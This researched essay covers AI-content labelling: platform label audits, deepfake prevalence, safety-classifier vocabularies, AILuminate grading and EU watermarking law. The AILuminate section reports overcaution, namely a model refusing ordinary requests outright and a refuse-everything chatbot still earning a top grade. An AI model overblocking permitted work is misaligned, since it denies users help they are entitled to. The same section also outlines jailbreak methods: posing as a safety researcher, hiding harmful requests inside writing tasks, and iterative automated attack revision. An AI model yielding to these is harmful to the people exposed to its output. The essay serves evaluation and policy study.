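A shared metadata format isn't enough to ensure that platforms label AI outputs. TikTok's policy is to label files that have C2PA metadata, but it labelled none of the files from OpenAI or Runway. X labelled every file from four of the tools, including its own Grok, and none from the other six. The videos from Kling and HappyHorse had the same kind of tag, yet three platforms labelled HappyHorse's and only TikTok labelled Kling's.

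Luma's files had a visible watermark but no machine-readable marker, yet two of them still got labels. Instagram and YouTube must therefore sometimes rely on other evidence. YouTube introduced its own detection system in May 2026. Creators can remove labels that this system applies, but not labels based on more reliable signals. That seems sensible, because the system will sometimes label genuine videos.

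Rijsbosch and colleagues also downloaded their posts to see which marks remained. The platforms had stripped most of the metadata, but Google's and OpenAI's verification tools could still recognise their companies' files. Only TikTok consistently added its own mark to the files it had labelled. So someone who saves an AI video from another platform and reposts it will often upload a file with no metadata about its origin, even if they aren't trying to hide anything. A platform could still identify the video if it had a watermark and the platform checked for it.

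The researchers posted only a few files, all from one account on one day, so each individual cell in the table is weak evidence. A different video from Kling might have been labelled. But the files were easy cases for labelling, because the researchers posted them exactly as they came from the tools.

### Fakes in circulation

In late August 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues also collected 10,722 public posts from the same four platforms. They used 15 keywords for topics where fakes could do harm, such as "migrants" and "explosion", and five about AI itself, such as "deepfake".

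| Platform | Risk-keyword posts with an AI label | AI-keyword posts with an AI label | Labels visible without opening the description | Labels added by the creator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 19% | 74% | 60% | 42% |
| TikTok | 11% | 50% | 100% | 37% |
| X | 1% | 18% | 100% | Unknown |
| YouTube | 5% | 33% | 82% | Unknown |

The first two columns don't show how much the platforms missed, because nobody knows how many of the 10,722 posts were AI-generated. X may label less than Instagram, or its users may post less AI content.

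To find out what was missing, three of the researchers examined a random subset of 500 posts, 125 from each platform. They counted a post as a deepfake if it was generated or altered, looked realistic, and could pass for something genuine. Following the European Commission's guidelines, they included scenes that didn't imitate a real event, as long as what was shown could plausibly have existed. They judged each post as someone with little experience of digital media might see it.

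The study found 75 deepfakes, including invented war footage and fake segments hidden inside longer compilations. Of the 400 posts collected with risk keywords, 43 were deepfakes, and 14 of those (33%, the study's headline result) had an AI label. The median deepfake in the subset had 160,000 views.

The 33% comes from only 43 posts, so sampling error alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 20% to 48%. The rates for individual platforms rest on about 11 deepfakes each, too few to rank the platforms. The coders disagreed fairly often before settling each case by discussion, and they counted a post as AI only if they saw clear signs. They probably missed some of the best fakes, because five posts that they thought were genuine or couldn't decide about had an AI label.

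Rijsbosch and colleagues add that the figures come from particular keywords and a few weeks of data, so they aren't rates for whole platforms. The sample also left out anything the platforms had already deleted. When the researchers rechecked the deepfakes two to four weeks later, four had disappeared, three of them from TikTok.

Visible marks inside the pictures added little disclosure. Of 141 AI-generated or computer-rendered posts in the subset, 31 had a watermark or a line of text that disclosed their origin, but 25 of those already had a platform label or a mention of AI in the caption. The only visible mark on 14 of them was a small Gemini symbol in the corner, which many viewers wouldn't recognise.

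### Comparing the audits

Other audits from 2025 and 2026 give labelling rates from 14% to 67%, mainly because they measured different things.

| Audit | What it checked | Share labelled |
|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics, June 2025 | AI posts in TikTok's top search results | 42%, then 59% |
| AI Forensics, summer 2025 | Posts by 354 automated TikTok accounts | 45% |
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts of its own on five platforms | 33% |
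| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 files of its own on five platforms | 14% on Instagram, 67% on LinkedIn and Pinterest |
| Science Feedback, March 2026 | AI-generated misinformation on several platforms | 16.5% |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, August 2026 | Deepfakes found with risk keywords | 33% |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 59 uploads of their own on four platforms | 61% |

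The first audit shows that these figures are unstable. In *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*, Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025) searched TikTok for 13 hashtags from Spain, Germany and Poland, then repeated the searches ten days later. The share of AI posts with a label or another disclosure rose from 42% to 59%, although TikTok had presumably not changed much in that time. On Instagram they found only 13 AI posts, three of them labelled.

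Audits of uploads test whether a platform can read a fresh mark. Results from audits of posts in circulation also depend on whether creators disclosed their use of AI and whether the marks survived. AI Forensics' *Prompt, Upload, Repeat* (2025) examined the automated accounts and covered more than 43,000 posts over a month. According to the full report, *Agentic AI Accounts*, creators had labelled 42% of the AI posts and TikTok only 1.38%. The sample was skewed towards sexualised images of women because TikTok had learned to show these to the account the researchers used to collect posts.

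A year later TikTok was adding a much larger share of the labels itself. Creators had added only 37% of the labels that Rijsbosch and colleagues found on TikTok, whereas Stanusch and colleagues had found just one label that TikTok had added.

Instagram seems to have improved even faster. In March 2026 it labelled 15 of 105 synthetic images, according to Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, but in September it labelled 14 of 17 files. The March score was probably low because Instagram was reading IPTC's plain tag but not C2PA metadata, which Google and OpenAI use, according to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*. In September it labelled every file from both companies, so it has presumably started to read C2PA. The two tests also used different tools and may have counted labels differently, since Instagram puts some labels only in a post's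 description.

IPTC found similar mismatches elsewhere in March. LinkedIn read C2PA but not the plain tag, so it recognised everything from Google and OpenAI and nothing from Meta. Pinterest read both but couldn't handle the more complex C2PA data that Google used. YouTube recognised all of OpenAI's files in March but missed the only OpenAI video tested there in September, so a platform's success in one test may not carry over to another.

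Science Feedback's *SIMODS Report 2* (2026) is the audit most relevant to the argument that labels protect people from deception, because it covered only false or misleading content. It found that about a quarter of the misinformation it identified on TikTok, and a fifth on YouTube, was AI-generated. Across all platforms, only 16.5% of the AI-generated misinformation had a visible mark.

### Who gains from staying silent?

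The lower rate for misinformation makes sense, because a label hurts some creators more than others. A person who posts videos of animated cats loses little by disclosing that AI made them, since viewers can see that the cats aren't real and can enjoy the videos anyway. But someone who posts invented footage of an explosion as news needs viewers to believe it, so labelling it would defeat the purpose of the post, which isn't true for an adult site that uses the RTA tag.

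It is less clear whether labels put off viewers in general. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite two 2026 studies that found lower engagement with labelled AI content, but Stanusch and colleagues found no significant difference between labelled and unlabelled AI posts on TikTok. Their comparison is weak evidence, since creators chose which posts to label and may have left the label off posts where it would have reduced engagement. Creators' expectations also matter, and many may assume that a label reduces their views even if it doesn't.

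Platforms have given creators a better reason to worry about labelling. In summer 2026, LinkedIn began to recommend AI slop less often, and Snapchat stopped recommending wholly AI-generated videos in its Spotlight feed, according to Compare the Cloud's *Seven Major Platforms Have Independently Moved to Demote AI-Generated Content*. These policies may improve people's feeds, but if a platform demotes AI content, asking creators to declare it means asking them to give up viewers. ICRA's associate members, by contrast, labelled their sites to rank higher in search results.

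Creators also risk little by not labelling their content. X doesn't require them to label AI content, and Instagram's requirement covers video and audio but not still images. Among the automated accounts that AI Forensics studied, only 10% of creators labelled consistently. The accounts studied had 4.5 billion views in total, and some seemed to be selling products or guides to making money from AI videos.

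The platforms' incentives are harder to judge, but low priority explains their labelling failures better than rivalry does. Platforms often miss marks from rivals' tools, but in Indicator's first test, in October 2025, Google and Meta also regularly failed to label the output of their own tools. Brendan Quinn, IPTC's managing director, said that platforms have the engineers to adopt C2PA immediately and "simply need the will to prioritize it". IPTC promotes one of the formats involved, but Instagram's rapid improvement suggests that Quinn is right about the engineers.

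### What a label does to belief

An AI label shows how a picture was made, not whether the claim next to it is true, and many viewers seem to confuse the two.

Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, tested this with 1,354 people, who judged whether news posts were true. Some posts made true claims and others false ones, and each came with either an AI-generated picture or one made by a person. Earlier work on labelled images had used only misleading AI pictures, so it could show that labels reduced belief but not whether they reduced it in the right places. With all four combinations, the results were mixed:

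| Claim | Picture | Effect of labelling AI pictures |
|---|---|---|
| False | AI-generated | People believed the claim less |
| False | Made by a person | People believed the claim more |
| True | AI-generated | People were more reluctant to believe the claim |

Lawmakers want only the first of these effects. The participants seem to have used the label as a shortcut, treating a labelled picture as a sign of a false claim and an unlabelled one as a sign of a true claim. The second effect is my biggest worry about the policy, because people can mislead others without using AI. For example, an old photograph of a real flood, posted as if it were from today, would correctly have no AI label.

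Whether labels do more good than harm therefore depends on the mix of posts people see. In an invented example, labels stop 10 in every 100 viewers from believing a false claim with an AI picture, but mislead 5 in every 100 about a false claim with a genuine picture or a true claim with an AI picture. Someone whose feed has 10 false claims with AI pictures, 30 false claims with genuine pictures and 10 true claims with AI pictures would on average avoid one mistake and make two new ones. If the feed had 40 false claims with AI pictures instead of 10, that person would avoid four mistakes and still make two.

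Studies of other formats point in a similar direction, though not all agree. Höltervennhoff and colleagues describe an experiment by Altay and Gilardi in which AI labels reduced trust in news headlines even when the headlines were true or a person had written them. Li and Yang tested labels on articles and found no significant effect on how accurate people thought the text was. Two studies of deepfake videos found that warnings made viewers more suspicious of both genuine and fake videos, because they couldn't tell the two apart.

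A label's wording also affects what people take it to mean. In a study by Epstein and colleagues, people correctly connected "AI Generated" with the use of AI, but took "Deepfake" and "Manipulated" to mean that someone meant to mislead them. A platform could use the stronger words only for deceptive posts, but it would then have to judge each post's purpose, which no metadata or watermark records.

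Age ratings have raised a different worry, that a label attracts the people it is supposed to keep out. A teenager may see an 18 rating on a game as a recommendation. Hamilton's figures for films on American television give this idea little support, since warnings didn't raise the number of teenagers watching. But the total could have stayed the same if warnings attracted some teenagers while parents stopped others. The success of unrated DVDs fits the idea better, although buyers may have wanted the extra scenes. An AI label has no such obvious appeal. TikTok users shared AI posts about 1.15 times as often as other posts, whether or not the AI posts were labelled.

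Missing labels are a bigger problem for AI content. Earlier research on fact-checking found that when some false stories carry a warning, people put more trust in the stories without one, because they assume somebody has checked them. Höltervennhoff and colleagues' result for false claims with genuine pictures looks like the same effect.

The deepfake audit shows that a missing label should currently give viewers little reassurance. Of the 400 posts that Rijsbosch and colleagues found with risk keywords, 43 were deepfakes, or about 11%. Fourteen of these were labelled, so 29 of the other 386 posts, or about 8%, were also deepfakes. If 41 of the 43 had been labelled, only two of the other 359 posts would have been deepfakes, or about 0.6%. Viewers would then have good reason to trust unlabelled posts, so they would be more likely to believe the two remaining fakes. People who know how to remove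 the marks would be the most likely to get a fake past such a system.

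## Can safety ratings of AI outputs and systems be shared?

Raters can't review a chatbot's answers in advance, as they can a finished film. They can instead annotate individual answers for hazards or grade whole systems. Other companies, parents and schools can use these ratings only if they know what the ratings mean, but the organisations that issue them use different categories.

### One answer, three vocabularies

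AILuminate has 12 hazard categories. Llama Guard, Meta's classifier for checking what other models write, has 14, and OpenAI's moderation service, which developers use to screen text, has 13. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (Egal and Taskin, 2026) sets out the published definitions of all three and of 14 other systems.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how much paracetamol an adult can take. A classifier that followed the published definitions exactly would label four possible answers like this:

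| Chatbot's answer | AILuminate | Llama Guard | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct dose, with advice to ask a pharmacist | Acceptable | Specialized advice | No matching category |
| Correct dose, no disclaimer | Specialized advice | Specialized advice | No matching category |
| Dangerously high dose by mistake, with advice to ask a pharmacist | Acceptable | Specialized advice | No matching category |
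| Fatal dose, for a user who has said they want to die | Suicide and self-harm | Suicide and self-harm | Self-harm instructions |

AILuminate passes the third answer because its evaluators are instructed to check whether medical advice has a disclaimer, not whether it is accurate (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, *AILuminate*, 2025). Two people without medical training can easily agree on whether an answer has a disclaimer. But under this rule, an answer that could kill someone passes if it has a disclaimer, and a correct answer fails if it doesn't.

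The labels also don't convert into each other. Software can't derive AILuminate's verdict from Llama Guard's "specialized advice" label, because the label doesn't record whether the answer had a disclaimer. OpenAI's result is even easier to misread. The service has no category for risky medical advice, so a receiver might take an empty result to mean that the service checked for it and found none.

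Categories with similar names can also cover different content. OpenAI's "violence" category covers any content that depicts death or injury, while those of AILuminate and Llama Guard cover only answers that enable, encourage or endorse violent crime. A factual report of a bombing would therefore get a violence label from OpenAI and none from the other two. MSNBC had the same problem with its news stories in 1997.

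Researchers who need to combine data from several systems have written tables that translate one set of safety categories into another, but the translations lose some distinctions. *Lost in Localization* (2025) maps the categories of 11 safety classifiers onto those of RabakBench, a multilingual safety test. OpenAI's separate categories for sexual content and sexual content involving minors both become "Sexual", so anyone who received only the translated label could not tell child abuse material from erotica. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) merges AILuminate's 12 hazards into seven, with hate and defamation in one category. When it converts that category back, a racist slur is labeled as both hate and defamation. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety test for Arabic models, found that some categories in another dataset matched no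 single hazard, and counted them as harmful anyway.

These conversions are good enough for a researcher counting harmful answers, but much less useful to a school that wants to block erotica and allow medical advice. IARC avoided this problem for games by keeping the facts about each game and letting each region apply its own rules. An AI label could record that an answer gives a dose and includes a disclaimer, and each recipient could decide how to treat the answer. This works less well for self-harm, because deciding whether an answer "encourages" it already requires judgement.

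Some situations have no category in any of these vocabularies. Egal and Taskin found 144 categories with definitions clear enough to classify. Of these, 104 describe what the model produces, 25 describe what the user intends, and 15 describe the user's situation or the effect on the user. None covers a child who tells a chatbot that somebody is hurting them. The researchers sent six chatbots five invented messages of this kind, including one in which a child mentions violence at home while asking for help with homework. None of the 30 replies asked the open follow-up question that specialists in interviewing children recommend. The test can't show that the missing category caused the poor replies, but a company that wanted to flag such a conversation to another would have no standard label for it.

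### How often do classifiers agree?

Two programs may also disagree about the same answer when they use the same categories. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Labels*, had people judge 236 chatbot responses as safe or unsafe, then compared several kinds of automatic judge with them:

| Automatic judge | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Trained safety classifiers | 69–87% |
| General AI models with a generic safety instruction | 81–87% |
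| General AI models with a checklist written for each prompt | 89–95% |

Llama Guard 4 agreed with human judgments 84% of the time. Another classifier, Qwen3Guard, has a "controversial" label as well as "safe" and "unsafe". It scored 87% when the researchers counted "controversial" as unsafe and 81% when they counted it as safe. How a receiver treats a middle rating can therefore matter as much as which classifier it chooses.

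With the generic instruction, two of the general models agreed with each other on 80% of responses, though their figures imply that they would have agreed on about 55% by chance. With checklists of the harms a response to each prompt could do and the exceptions to allow, every pair of models agreed on at least 93%. Vague instructions therefore seem to cause much of the disagreement, as vague categories did when developers rated their own phone apps.

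Most of the researchers work at Tencent, and a Tencent model wrote the checklists and was also the best judge, but a small model from another company reached 90% with the same checklists. The study compared only verdicts of safe or unsafe. Agreement on the exact category and severity can't be higher than that, because judges who disagree about whether an answer is harmful also disagree about its category and severity.

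### A label that another company could use

A usable annotation needs more than a category. An invented record for the paracetamol answer might look like this:

```
{
  "output": "sha256:41d7...e09c",
  "issuer": "labels.example",
  "vocabulary": "Example Hazards 2.1",
  "category": "medical advice",
  "severity": 1,
  "confidence": 0.93,
  "date": "2026-12-05T09:30:00Z",
  "signature": "MEUCIQ...x7Q="
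}
```

| Field | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Output (a hash of the exact text) | Somebody could move a mild label onto a different answer |
| Issuer | The receiver could not decide whether to trust the label, or know where to complain |
| Vocabulary and version | The same code could mean different things, as when Internet Explorer 7 expected ICRA's list and got RSACi's |
| Category | Every receiver would have to block the same things |
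| Severity | Software would treat a mild insult like a death threat |
| Confidence | Software could not send doubtful cases to a person |
| Date | The receiver could not tell an old label from its correction |
| Signature | Anyone could forge or alter the record |

Severity and confidence are easy to confuse. A classifier may be 99% sure that one answer is slightly rude and 40% sure that another explains how to make a weapon. A moderator who has time to check only one should check the second.

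The hash causes the most practical difficulty. "Yes, you can take both together" is good or terrible advice depending on the question, so the hash has to cover the prompt as well as the answer. But a receiver who has only the answer can't recalculate the hash, and changing a single comma also breaks the match. Such labels will therefore work best when one company's software passes an exchange directly to another's, and worst when a user pastes an answer into an email.

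### Third-party labels on Bluesky

The social network Bluesky has something close to the third-party labels that PICS's designers imagined, though it uses them for people's posts and accounts, not for chatbot answers. Anyone can run a labelling service, which attaches short labels such as "rude" or "threat". Users can report posts to a service, choose which services to follow, and decide what the app does with posts that have each label, such as hiding them. Bluesky's central server collects the labels and applies each user's choices to their feed.

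Bluesky opened the system to outside labellers on 15 March 2024. By 1 May, 62 accounts had announced themselves as labelling services, according to *Looking AT the Blue Skies of Bluesky* (2024). In 1997, a journalist could find only three rating systems for PICS. Bluesky's labellers had an easier start because the central server subscribes to every known service and they don't have to persuade any software company to read their labels. But the server has to store all the labels, so its workload grows with each new service. The count of 62 covers only the first seven weeks and doesn't show how many people used the services.

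Bluesky's own moderation service probably has far more influence than any outside labeller. As *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) points out, it applies to every account by default, while users have to find and subscribe to outside labellers, which limits their reach. Few parents turned on the V-chip, and there is little reason to expect most Bluesky users to look for outside labellers.

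The company also runs five labelling services for particular countries, to comply with demands from national authorities. Those for Germany, Turkey and Brazil have issued labels. Unlike other services, they don't publicly list the labels they use in their records. Lessig feared that governments would use PICS in this way, and some governments already use labelling on Bluesky in this way, through demands on the company.

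Even the main service has labels that outsiders can't interpret. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) left "!hide" and "!warn" out of its analysis because Bluesky did not describe them. Labels also appeared after long and irregular delays, from which the study inferred that people, not software, had made the decisions. Such delays are tolerable for a public post that people may read for days, but they would make a label useless on a chatbot's answer, which one person reads at once. Outside labellers also never see that answer.

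### Why not let the receiver classify it?

Archer's objection, that anyone able to classify content can ignore its labels, is stronger for AI outputs than it was for websites, because classifiers have become cheap to run and more flexible. The classifier with seven categories mentioned above runs on an ordinary processor, without the expensive chips that large models need. For another model in the RabakBench study, gpt-oss-safeguard, the researchers supplied the test's own categories as instructions, so they didn't have to convert between two sets of categories. A receiver with such a model can use whatever categories it likes and doesn't have to trust the company that produced the answer.

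The usual reply is that the producer has information the receiver lacks, such as the question, the earlier messages, the developer's hidden instructions and perhaps the user's age. A school's filter might receive only an answer giving the correct dose of paracetamol, while the chatbot company has a record of the user saying ten messages earlier that they wanted to die.

Current labels hardly use that advantage. Of the 39 categories in the three vocabularies, only OpenAI's category for a speaker who intends self-harm describes the user's condition. Adding more such categories would raise a privacy problem, because the labels would reveal to the school what the chatbot company knew about the user.

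Producers also have little reason to attach labels that make them look bad. A company that detects instructions for a nerve agent in its chatbot's answer should block the answer, not deliver it with a warning. Labels make more sense for material that suits some audiences and not others. AILuminate calls such categories "contextual hazards" and currently has two, sexual content and specialised advice. A company that sells an erotic chatbot to adults has much the same reason for labelling its output that a pornography site has for using the RTA tag. For most other hazards, the receiver is better off running its own classifier.

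### How AILuminate grades a system

Sharing safety ratings is more useful for AI systems than for individual outputs. A recipient can classify an answer it already has, but it can't easily find out how a chatbot will respond to thousands of prompts it hasn't tried. One tester can do that work and share the results with everybody.

AILuminate's official test sends a system 12,000 secret prompts, 1,000 for each hazard. Some imitate a user who asks for something harmful directly, and others imitate one who knows a simple trick, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. A group of AI models then judges whether each response breaks the rules, and people check a small share of the verdicts. Two calculations turn the verdicts into a grade:

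**score = rule-breaking responses ÷ all responses × 100%**

**ratio = the system's score ÷ the reference score**

| Grade | Condition |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Score of 0.1% or less |
| Very Good | Ratio of 0.5 or less |
| Good | Ratio between 0.5 and 1.5 |
| Fair | Ratio from 1.5 to just under 3 |
| Poor | Ratio of 3 or more |

The reference score comes from open models, which people can download, with fewer than 15 billion parameters. MLCommons takes the two that do best on the test and uses the worse of their scores. If they break the rules in 1.5% and 2% of responses, the reference score is 2%. A chatbot that breaks the rules in 108 of 12,000 responses scores 0.9%, which is 0.45 times the reference score and earns a grade of Very Good.

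Now suppose that better small models bring the reference score down to 1%. The same chatbot, giving the same answers, has a ratio of 0.9 and drops to Good. Ghosh and colleagues expected the reference to improve and wanted this to raise standards over time. Because the grade is relative, it is useful for choosing between products but less useful for deciding whether any of them is safe enough. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* describes Good both as a "competitive level of safety" and as the "minimum acceptable level". The formula supports only the first description, because a chatbot can match the best small open models even if they all fail too often for a particular use.

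The grades are also less precise than they look. MLCommons set its judging models to miss as few harmful responses as possible, so they wrongly flag many harmless ones. The same bias affects the reference models' scores, so much of the error cancels out in the ratio, but a system's margin of error can still cover more than one grade.

A chatbot that refused every request would get a grade of Excellent, because the test doesn't measure usefulness. MLCommons considers such systems rare, but there are milder cases. Li and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, had a low rate of unsafe responses but also low usefulness scores, partly because it often refused outright. A buyer who looked only at safety grades would reward the overblocking that made web filters unpopular.

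More seriously, the grade applies only to the kinds of user the test imitates. Li and colleagues gave 11 models a set of harmful requests, then hid similar requests inside ordinary-looking writing tasks. This raised each model's unsafe rate to between 1.9 and 8.4 times its previous level. The models also became less safe as conversations went on, but AILuminate's test stops after one answer. Its grades leave out attackers as skilled as the testing company PRISM Eval, which raised an attack's success rate from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds of automatic revision in a pilot study for AILuminate.

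An overall grade can also hide large differences between hazards. Three models in Li and colleagues' study had overall unsafe rates of 19% to 21%, but their rates on radiological and nuclear topics ranged from 12% to 26%. AILuminate publishes a separate grade for each hazard, and a hospital or school would learn more from those grades.

### What happens when the model changes?

If a change affects how a system answers, MLCommons treats the result as a different system, and the old grade doesn't carry over. Such changes include a new model, a new filter, a rewritten hidden instruction or a different setting for randomness. MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* require a company that quotes its grade to name the exact system, the benchmark and its version, the language, and the date it looked up the result. The company may compare grades only if they come from the same benchmark version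 and language.

These rules are sensible, but they make the grades go out of date quickly. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* grades two models from 2024 in English, Claude 3.5 Sonnet as Very Good and GPT-4o as Good. Those grades remain valid for the versions tested, but a buyer can learn very little from them about the models' successors. Grades can also differ between languages. Google's Gemma 2 9b got a Very Good in English but only a Good in French. That doesn't prove it is less safe in French, because each test has its own reference score.

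Most films never change after release, so their ratings rarely go out of date. But suppose a company updates a popular chatbot every two weeks, and testing each version takes a week. If software accepted only a grade for the current version, the chatbot would be ungraded half the time. The software would have to either block it every other week or allow it without a grade.

Testing before release would close the gap. In February, MLCommons (2026) announced a programme meant to let developers run the benchmark themselves while preparing for release. It also plans an AILuminate Risk Label that would summarise the results for people without technical training.

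But developers can decline to take part, even if their staff helped write the benchmark, as Nvidia's did. MLCommons' French results list models from xAI, Tencent and Nvidia that qualified for inclusion but have no grade, because the companies prohibited testing or asked MLCommons to leave the results out.

### Age ratings and nutrition labels

App stores could refuse to list chatbots that lack a safety grade, but the rating they already require wasn't designed for chatbots. In stores that use IARC, a chatbot's developer answers the same questionnaire as the maker of a football game. Some questions have definite answers, such as whether users can spend money or share their location. Questions about violence or sex are harder, because the app contains no fixed scenes and the developer can only describe what it is meant to allow. An update to the model could make those answers wrong without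 any change to the app on the user's phone.

Several groups have proposed a fuller label for AI systems, often modelled on the nutrition panel that RSAC copied in 1996. People seem to find short labels easier to use than long reports. In *Impact Assessment Card*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) asked 235 people to write an email for or against a proposed AI system. Those given a one-page card of its risks and benefits wrote better emails, and finished faster, than those given the full report. In *Bridging the Communication Gap*, Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025) showed labels for two image-recognition models to 16 people, most of whom worked with AI. The participants liked the labels' simplicity but disagreed about whether developers should certify themselves. Neither study tested whether people notice when a label is false.

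Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a machine-readable nutrition label for AI systems, called a risk manifest. Their short example describes an invented system that helps hospitals decide which patients to treat first. The example lists the system's purpose, training data source, two measures of bias, energy use and risk level under EU law, and includes a warning that nobody has validated the system for children. It has no figures on harmful answers, although the full design has a place for safety information.

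The manifest repeats PICS's main design choice by standardizing the format but not what to measure. A developer may choose which definition of fairness to report, as long as the manifest names it. Regulators with different definitions can all read the file, but a regulator that wants a different measure can't calculate it from the reported number. IARC's approach would require the manifest to include the underlying results for each group of patients.

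Wasi and colleagues take a more promising approach to adoption, based on the software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a program's components that spread after the US government began to ask its suppliers for one. Governments and hospitals could similarly refuse to buy AI systems without a manifest, acting as gatekeepers like the shops that refused to stock unrated games. Manifests would reach business software sooner than the free chatbots that most people use.

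A digital signature on a manifest proves that nobody has altered the figures, but the developer could still have chosen a flattering test. Wasi and colleagues suggest that independent auditors rerun the tests on the same data, and that certifiers withdraw approval if the system performs worse in use. Rerunning a test would expose invented results but not a test that was too easy. AILuminate's secret prompts are a better safeguard against that because the developer neither chooses them nor sees them in advance. A manifest would be more trustworthy if it had to include a grade from a test of that kind and the exact version of the system tested.

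## What do AI labelling laws require?

The European Union, China and California have adopted AI labelling laws since 2024. The laws require companies to disclose that AI made or altered content, which provides much less information than a safety grade would. They differ most in what they require of platforms, which still miss or remove many of the marks that AI tools add.

### Article 50

The EU's labelling rules, in Article 50 of its AI Act, have applied since 2 August 2026. Providers, the companies that offer an AI system under their own name, must put machine-readable marks on the pictures, video, audio and text it generates, and make sure people can detect the marks. They must also make sure people know when they are talking to a chatbot, unless it is obvious. Deployers, the organisations and people who use an AI system professionally, must visibly disclose deepfakes and some AI-written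 text on matters of public interest, such as politics or health. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, deployers can't rely on the provider's machine-readable mark for this, because viewers must be able to notice the disclosure without special tools.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which it approved on 20 July, give examples of what these duties cover but don't bind the courts. A provider needn't mark corrected spelling, a translation, a colourised photograph or computer code, but must mark a summary or a picture with a person added. A deepfake doesn't have to imitate a real person or event. A realistic video of an invented flood counts as one because the flood could have happened, but a video of a dragon doesn't.

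Article 50 has a lighter rule for satire and art, where the disclosure must not spoil the work. Text needs no label if somebody has reviewed its substance, not just its spelling, and a person or company takes editorial responsibility for it. A newspaper can therefore publish AI-written articles without a label if its editors review them this way, and media companies that sign the EU's code of practice may use their existing editorial procedures, as Munch (2026) notes in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*.

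The largest exemption is for personal use. The table shows who would have a duty if somebody used an AI tool to make the flood video:

| Who handles the video | Duty under Article 50 |
|---|---|
| The company that offers the AI tool | Mark the file and provide a way to detect the mark |
| A news website that makes the video with the tool | Show a visible label |
| An influencer who makes it and regularly earns money from such posts | Show a visible label |
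| A private person who makes it and posts it for fun | None |
| The platform that hosts the post | None |

The private person's video may frighten as many people as the influencer's. The file should still contain the provider's mark, so the platform could label the video. The Commission "strongly" encourages platforms, but doesn't require them, to preserve marks and help people detect AI content. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms to reduce serious risks from disinformation. Labelling deepfakes is one way to do that, but the Act doesn't require platforms to read every mark.

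### Deadlines and fines

Systems on the EU market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to start marking their output. The extension didn't apply to new systems or to deployers. In September, Rijsbosch and colleagues found machine-readable marks in the output of nine of ten popular tools, but EU law didn't yet require the older tools to add any. Repeating the audit now would test compliance better.

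The maximum fine for most companies is:

**€15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher**

For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum fine is the lower of the two amounts. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could pay up to €300 million, and a start-up with a turnover of €2 million up to €60,000. Even the smaller fine is a more serious threat than websites faced for sending Internet Explorer a false privacy code.

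The threat also depends on the chance of being caught. National authorities do most of the enforcement, while the Commission's AI Office handles companies that build a system on their own general-purpose model, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT. Anyone affected can complain. But 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would be their contact point. No authority seems to have announced a fine under Article 50 yet, but the extension ended only three days ago, so this is little evidence of how strict enforcement will be.

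### Two marks in every file

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as this is technically feasible, but doesn't name a method. A voluntary code of practice, published on 10 June 2026, gives the details. Companies that sign the code can follow it to show that they comply with Article 50. Others have to prove that their own methods are adequate, and can expect more questions from regulators.

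*Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) concluded that no single kind of mark currently meets all four requirements for most content. Signatories therefore have to add both digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark to pictures, audio, video and documents, as OpenAI does for ChatGPT's pictures. They must also test their marks against deliberate attacks and ordinary changes such as cropping, compression, and printing and scanning.

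The code doesn't set a pass mark for these tests. Until regulators recognise a common benchmark, each company uses its own. Regulators can ask for the documentation and access to the tools, so companies aren't purely certifying themselves, but a company could still choose tests that its watermark is likely to pass.

Text copied from a chatbot has nowhere to store metadata, so the code requires only a watermark, and only for passages longer than 200 tokens, or about 150 words. One common method uses a secret key to divide the model's vocabulary in half before each word, then makes the model slightly more likely to pick from the favoured half. Readers notice nothing, but anyone with the key can count the favoured words. Suppose this raises their share from 50% to 60%:

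| Length in tokens | Favoured tokens in typical unmarked text | Favoured tokens in typical marked text | Chance that unmarked text scores as high as typical marked text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | 30 | 10% |
| 200 | 100 | 120 | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 600 | Less than one in a billion |

A school that used 120 favoured tokens as its threshold for 200-token answers would wrongly accuse about 30 of every 10,000 honest students. It would also miss nearly half of the watermarked answers, because many of them contain slightly fewer favoured tokens than average. With 1,000-token answers, both problems almost disappear unless the student paraphrases the text.

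Some critics argued that steering a model's choice of words must make its writing worse. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, replied that this happens only in very short texts, and that the drafters had discussed the 200-token threshold with the major AI companies (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*). Anthropic says the watermark planned for future Claude models has no practical effect on quality and can't be traced to a person or a chat.

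### Who can check for a mark?

Signatories must offer a free tool that detects their marks and explains the result in plain terms. A company with fewer than a million monthly users may charge very heavy users of a tool that is expensive to run, but never journalists, researchers or regulators. The company must delete uploaded files immediately after the check.

As an exception, a company may limit its detector for watermarks in copied text to verified experts, because short passages give unreliable results. These experts include regulators, fact-checkers and educational institutions. A university could therefore check a student's essay with a tool that the student isn't allowed to use. The restriction prevents some careless accusations, but it also makes mistaken ones harder to challenge.

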